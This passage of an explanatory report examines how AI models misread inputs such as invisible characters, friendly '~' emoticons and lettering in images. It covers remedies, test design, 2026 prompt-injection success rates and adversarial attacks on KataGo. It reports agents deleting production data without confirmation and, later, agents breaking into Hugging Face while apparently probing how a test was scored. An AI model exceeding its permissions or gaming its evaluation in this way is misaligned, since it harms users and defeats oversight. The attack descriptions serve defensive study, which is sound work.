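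Developers could instead keep the tokeniser and train the model on the same words split into tokens in different ways. This should help small models most. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B one character per token, without any noise, its score on maths problems fell from 85.3% to 58.6%, and Llama3.1-8B's fell from 82.8% to 69.6%. The largest models lost only a few points in the same test, so the training would help them little. It also wouldn't teach a model to ignore invisible characters, which caused most of the drop in performance in that study.

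A pixel-based language model receives text as a picture, so the two versions of "cat" look the same to it and invisible characters disappear. However, in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, most vision-language models answered questions less accurately when the questions were shown as pictures, and small or unusual print lowered accuracy further. A model that only sees shapes would also be fooled by a web address with Cyrillic letters, just as people are. To detect the substitution, it needs the code points as well as the picture.

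### Changing how a model reads images

Giving the model the same image at several sizes is a low-compute remedy for hidden or layered lettering. İncidelen and colleagues' models could read the outlined text only in the large images and the shaded text almost only in the small ones, so a model would need both sizes to read both kinds of text. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the large image takes 256 patches and the small one takes 4, so the extra copy adds less than 2% to the total.

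The researchers didn't test whether a model that received both copies would report both texts correctly. The model would also have to decide which text the user meant. The right size depends on the lettering, so a fixed pair of sizes would fail on some images. Shrinking didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with Peng and colleagues' photographs, but training on suitable images helped the one model they trained.

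Typographic attacks need a different remedy, because the model reads the words correctly but mistakes them for the name of the object. When Westerhoff and colleagues covered the writing in their photographs, even a CLIP model that the notes had usually misled almost always chose the correct label for the object. A robot could similarly identify objects in a copy of the image with all the writing covered, and read the writing separately. A note that says "taxi" could then no longer make it mistake a clock for a taxi. But the robot would have to find all the writing first, and sometimes the words are the best evidence of what an object is, as with two medicine bottles of the same shape.

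A car has to obey stop signs, so its designers can't solve the problem by covering the words. They could instead limit which of the car's decisions a sign can affect. A separate system that detects pedestrians, for example, could stop the car whatever the language model outputs in response to a placard. This would prevent the worst outcome in the "Proceed" example, but a false sign could still send the car down the wrong road.

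### Telling the model what to expect

Developers can easily change a model's instructions without retraining it. Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the noise from a maths problem before solving it. In some tests without extended reasoning, they also showed it an example. The table gives the model's accuracy by the number of invisible characters after each visible one.

| Mode and prompt | One | Two | Three |
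|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no instruction | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Thinking, told to remove noise | 72.8% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Not thinking, no instruction | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Not thinking, told to remove noise | 66.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Not thinking, shown an example | 78.8% | 20.8% | 8.5% |

The instruction helped a lot with light noise and very little with heavy noise. It worked by making the model write out the problem in clean form. Without the instruction or extended reasoning, the model wrote out a correct version in only 22.4% of its answers, and it solved the problem in 93% of those. When its version contained mistakes, it solved 28%, no better than the 33% it solved without writing out the problem.

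For invisible characters, instructing the model about the noise is a poor substitute for a short program that deletes them. The developer also has to know what kind of noise to expect. A misleading instruction can even create errors. Some of the models that İncidelen and colleagues tested described a second text that did not exist because the prompt had mentioned one.

Jiang and colleagues had less success with emoticons. On 210 requests, they separately tried asking the model to think step by step, telling it to separate its reasoning from its actions, and warning it that the user liked emoticons. Averaged over the six models, the confusion ratio was about 42% without these prompts and between 41.6% and 42.2% with them. The warning lowered Gemini's ratio from 39.1% to 35.2% but raised GLM's from 49.0% to 52.6%. With so few requests, changes of this size may be due to chance.

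Jiang and colleagues suspect that the confusion lies deep in the models' representations, where prompts have little influence. A simpler explanation is also possible, because many of the requests left out the object of the command. A model that correctly ignored the emoticon in "Now remove !o~0!" still had to guess what to remove, and a warning about emoticons couldn't supply the missing file name.

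In such a case the model should ask, which the six models almost never did. Training could make models ask more often, but a model asks only when it detects an ambiguity, and one that reads `~` as the home directory may not detect any. A model that asked about every symbol would soon annoy its users.

### Limiting the damage

An agent's software can require confirmation for certain actions even when the model is confident. Jiang and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. The message should state exactly what will be deleted. A user who sees only "Delete the directory?" will think of tmp and agree, while "Delete /home/anna and everything in it?" gives them a chance to catch the mistake. The software should take this description from the command itself, because a summary by the model could repeat the model's error. Even with clear messages, frequent requests would get people used to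 clicking "yes" without reading.

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when nobody is monitoring the agent. If the operating system lets it change files only in one project folder, a command to delete the home directory fails, whether the cause was an emoticon, a typo or a prompt injection. But the agent could still delete the wrong file inside the project, and an agent with very few permissions can't do much useful work.

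*Reverse CAPTCHA* offers some indirect evidence that permissions matter. It tested whether five models would follow instructions hidden in invisible characters. Without tools, they followed them at most 17% of the time, but tools made it much easier for them to decode the hidden text. There is therefore less reason to let an assistant run code if it only summarises emails than if it writes programs.

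The best protection against mistakes inside the permitted area is to make actions reversible. The agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or the system can save a copy before each change. This takes storage space, and someone still has to notice the error before the copy expires. A delivered message can't be reliably recalled, and a payment may be hard to recover, so confirmation suits these actions better.

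These limits don't make the model read more accurately, and they don't protect a user who acts on a wrong answer. The visitor to LayerX's page, for example, would have run the dangerous command on their own computer, with their own permissions.

### What a sound test needs

If a developer claims to have fixed the problem with the friendly `~`, a tester should first check that people understand the requests, by showing them to a group and recording what they think each one means. İncidelen and colleagues did this for their images, and told participants not to guess when unsure. Using a language model as the judge, as Tran did, is cheaper but can't replace testing with people.

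The tester should also run every request without the `~`. If the model deletes the wrong folder in both versions, the `~` didn't cause the error. The results for individual requests matter as well as the average. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers from each of several models but left their average accuracy almost unchanged. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

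The test should also include symbols that the developer didn't use when making the fix, because the fix may work only on the symbols used to make it. Eger and colleagues found that training on altered text helped their pronunciation software with accented letters, which may already have appeared in its training data, but not with a more varied set of replacements that hadn't appeared there.

At least one tester should know how the defence works and try to get around it, as a real attacker would. A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried a different kind of attack. Gilmer and colleagues showed this by altering only the background of handwritten digits.

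Finally, the tester has to count the harmless inputs that the fix makes the system mishandle. Some users do mean their home directory when they type `~`, and a model that always ignores the symbol would misread them. These errors can mainly affect particular groups. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner meant to protect agents that make payments, and its false alarms were concentrated in Hebrew policy text, blocks of code and numbered tutorials.

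Shill and Nandi show that a test can mislead when it alters only the inputs a system is supposed to catch. On clean text, one of their detectors gave a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one 75% of the time. When they put invisible characters into only the machine-written texts, this rose to 99.6%, so the characters seemed to improve the detector. When they put them into the human texts too, it fell to 57.6%, not far above chance. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of clean human texts, the detector flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters.

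Moving the threshold doesn't necessarily help. The detector in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts. A much stricter threshold reduced this to zero, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts, down from 98.5%.

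## How much does this matter for severe and catastrophic risk?

An agent that deletes someone's files because of a friendly `~` harms one person, who may have a backup. A severe harm would be something like a ruined company or several deaths. A catastrophe would mean thousands of deaths, or lasting damage to services that a whole country depends on. The argument that misread inputs could lead to harm on that scale runs as follows:

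1. AI models act with growing authority.
2. They take in more material from strangers, and in more forms.
3. They misread some inputs that people read correctly.
4. People who check the same material may notice nothing wrong.
5. Many systems run copies of the same model, so one flaw can affect them all.
6. A small misreading could therefore cause very large harm.

### How well do the premises hold up?

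Models are gaining authority. Anthropic says browser agents can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", agents that run all the time and are "built to handle everything". But controlling a browser or office software is very different from controlling a power station, and a mistake in a form seldom threatens lives.

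An agent that opens web pages or emails has to process what strangers have written. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model and its safety tests, warns that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

Many experiments have shown that older and smaller models misread some inputs that people read easily. There is less evidence about the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed most of the writing hidden in photographs, but nobody seems to have published a test of how they handle emoticons in commands.

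Someone who checks the user's request won't notice a problem, because the request is fine. They could catch the error by checking the command the agent writes, but people don't always check carefully. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that dependence on AI tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's results without enough scrutiny.

Shared flaws matter because they can make many agents fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each send an agent to the same web page, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of going wrong. On average, two go wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than ten go wrong is less than one in 100,000. If the agents are identical and always react in the same way, there is a 0.2% chance that all 1,000 go wrong together. Real agents fall between these cases, because they have different instructions and permissions,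 and even the same model varies from one attempt to the next.

The conclusion still doesn't follow from the five premises alone. Suppose agents handle ten million requests a day, one request in 1,000 contains a symbol that could pass for code, the agents turn 1% of those into a harmful command, and safeguards miss 1% of the harmful commands. The result is

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 harmful command a day.

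These numbers are invented, but they show how rare errors can add up to a steady flow of accidents, none of them catastrophic. For a catastrophe, a single error has to affect something much more important than a folder, or the same error has to hit many systems before anyone can stop it.

### Superhuman at Go and still easy to beat

More capable models may still make such mistakes. The best-known evidence for this comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not access its parameters.

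KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits". The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits per move, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker at that setting. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

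The attacker is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

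In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. A later version won all 50 test games against the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. In the last column of the table, the defended program had 65,536 visits per move.

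| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions that people had collected | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against a series of new attackers | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 2.5%, with less search | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. To a person they differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch. The researchers also found a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training the attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

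The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But when they published the paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025, they still reported that none of the three defences withstood attackers trained specifically to beat them.

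Go programs differ from language models in ways that limit the comparison. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas language models learn from text written by people and may pick up more human habits. Finding the ring attack also took a deliberate search, equivalent to more than 2,000 days of computing on a single powerful chip, whereas people add a `~` to a message without any such search. But the results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make a mistake that an amateur would avoid, and that success against known attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones.

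### What the system cards of 2026 report

Developers regularly publish figures on how often prompt injections succeed. The table uses results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned at length. Only the last column includes Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check the material that reaches the model and block dangerous actions.

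| Model | Writing code | Controlling a desktop | Using a browser | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |

Greater capability doesn't guarantee greater resistance to attack. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. But the most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, was also the most resistant of the three in a test that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, but Anthropic, which makes Opus 5,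 published this comparison and had an interest in the result.

Models' resistance to attacks improved quickly within the year. VentureBeat reports from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attack on a model controlling a desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 14 desktop scenarios with 200 attempts each, and attacks succeeded in only one scenario. The two tests were probably similar, since 78.6% matches 11 out of 14, though the attacks may have changed. OpenAI reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer.

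Averages can hide weak spots. If every attempt against Opus 5 in the coding test had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would be expected to break

1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

of the scenarios. The attacker actually broke 13 of 40, or about 33%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, while others withstood every attempt.

The result of zero successful attacks with safeguards comes from 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result with OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

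The Go results raise the question of whether the attackers in these tests had trained against the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding test, they had trained on earlier models. This resembles testing a repaired KataGo against the old attacker, so the low rates may be too optimistic. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to produce the 99.79% figure, although it also commissioned outside tests. Anthropic points out, however, that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times without anyone noticing, which real attackers usually can't do.

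These figures also don't measure how well a model reads. A `~` typed to sound friendly contains no planted instruction, so a model could resist every prompt injection and still misread the `~` and delete the wrong folder. A safeguard that blocks dangerous actions might prevent the deletion.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the broadest official assessment of these risks. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

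The same group's update from three months earlier, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that prompt injection was succeeding less often and that developers were combining several safeguards in case one failed. Aikido Security, which sells security software, interprets the 2026 edition's figures similarly but stresses that success rates were still relatively high. The newest models in those figures came out in August 2025, so the figures don't cover the improvements of 2026.

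The report was reassuring about one route to catastrophe. It found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, as quoted by TechInformed. That finding is less reassuring now that OpenAI's September card says GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An agent that can do more by itself can also do more damage if it misreads its task or follows a stranger's instruction.

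### Why the harm may stay limited

Attackers usually have easier methods than exploiting a model's reading mistakes, such as stealing a password or covering a stop sign with a bag. Even against language models, ordinary words may work better than strange characters. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts with disguised text succeeded, while persuasion in a single message succeeded 7.63% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. It concludes that disguise alone no longer works as an attack on leading models.

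Persuasion had succeeded only 0.42% of the time against the previous version, Fable 5. So an update can make a model easier to attack, and a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

Readable inputs also leave evidence. After an accident, an investigator can find the emoticon in the message or the sign in the camera's recording, and developers can add the case to their tests. This helps prevent a second accident, but it can't undo permanent damage from the first.

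Many of these failures are narrow enough to fix one at a time. Wang and colleagues first tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game and made it lose. They added a simple rule about when it could pass, and the trick then failed in all 1,000 test games. The next round of training against the repaired program produced the ring attack, so fixing one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. But each repair still helps, because it forces an attacker to search for a new flaw instead of reusing an old trick.

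### What caused the agent incidents that came to light in 2026?

Nobody seems to have publicly traced any serious agent incident disclosed in 2026 to a misread symbol or image. The closest known case, an accident like the one with the `~`, comes from one user's social media post in 2025.

AI agents have done real damage for reasons other than misread inputs. The security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved, in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The Russian news site RIAMO gives more detail in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which an agent deleted data. In April 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS deleted the working database and its backups within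 seconds. An internal agent at Amazon's cloud business caused an outage of about 13 hours.

In almost all the cases, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and ran a dangerous command without asking for confirmation. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. The company sells tools for controlling AI agents, so this conclusion suits its business, but it also fits the details of the cases.

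The most serious incident of the year had yet another cause. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This suggests the agents went far beyond their task, and the explanation involves no misread input.

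Public reports may miss some cases because they often describe what an agent deleted without quoting the user's exact request. A misread symbol could have caused a few of these deletions, but no published evidence shows that one did.

### Accidents, misuse and false confidence

Misread inputs could cause harm in three ways. An agent could make a mistake without any attacker, someone could exploit the weakness, or developers could trust a model too much because they tested it only on ordinary text.

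Accidents have the longest record of actual damage, but that record covers agents in general, not just those that misread inputs. For a misread symbol to cause a catastrophe, an agent would need to control something like a power grid or the doses of a widely used medicine, act before anyone could intervene, and have no separate system in place to block the action. That arrangement would be badly designed even if the model could read perfectly, because a typing error or a faulty sensor could cause the same damage.

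Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. Constantin (2026) describes in *AI agent security* how four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Neither article is specifically about readable symbols. The senders of the phishing emails did use disguised words on a large scale, but it isn't clear that they gained anything from it.

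Misuse could become catastrophic if one planted input got past the surrounding safeguards and worked on many copies of a model at once, or on a single agent with access to something vital. It could also become catastrophic if a disguised request got a model to reveal dangerous knowledge that the person asking couldn't easily find elsewhere and had the skill and materials to use. In either case, fixing the misreading would make little difference to the risk if a plainly worded attack could achieve the same thing.

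The experimental evidence is strongest for false confidence. Models that scored nearly the same on clean maths problems scored very differently once the text contained invisible characters, and the results with emojis suggest that a safety test in plain words can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Other gaps in testing have similar effects. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that single-message tests and whole-conversation tests ranked leading models in a different order. According to their latest cards, OpenAI tests harmful requests that combine words and pictures, and Anthropic tests browser attacks that can reach the model through screenshots. These tests check whether a model refuses the requests or resists the attacks, but a model that does both can still misread a harmless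 message.

False confidence in a model becomes dangerous when someone relies on a test result to give the model more authority or to remove a human check. For this to cause a catastrophe, people would have to give the model control over something vital, largely because of such tests, and the model would then have to encounter a kind of input that the tests left out. The remaining safeguards would also have to fail on that input, which is more likely if their developers tested them on the same ordinary text.
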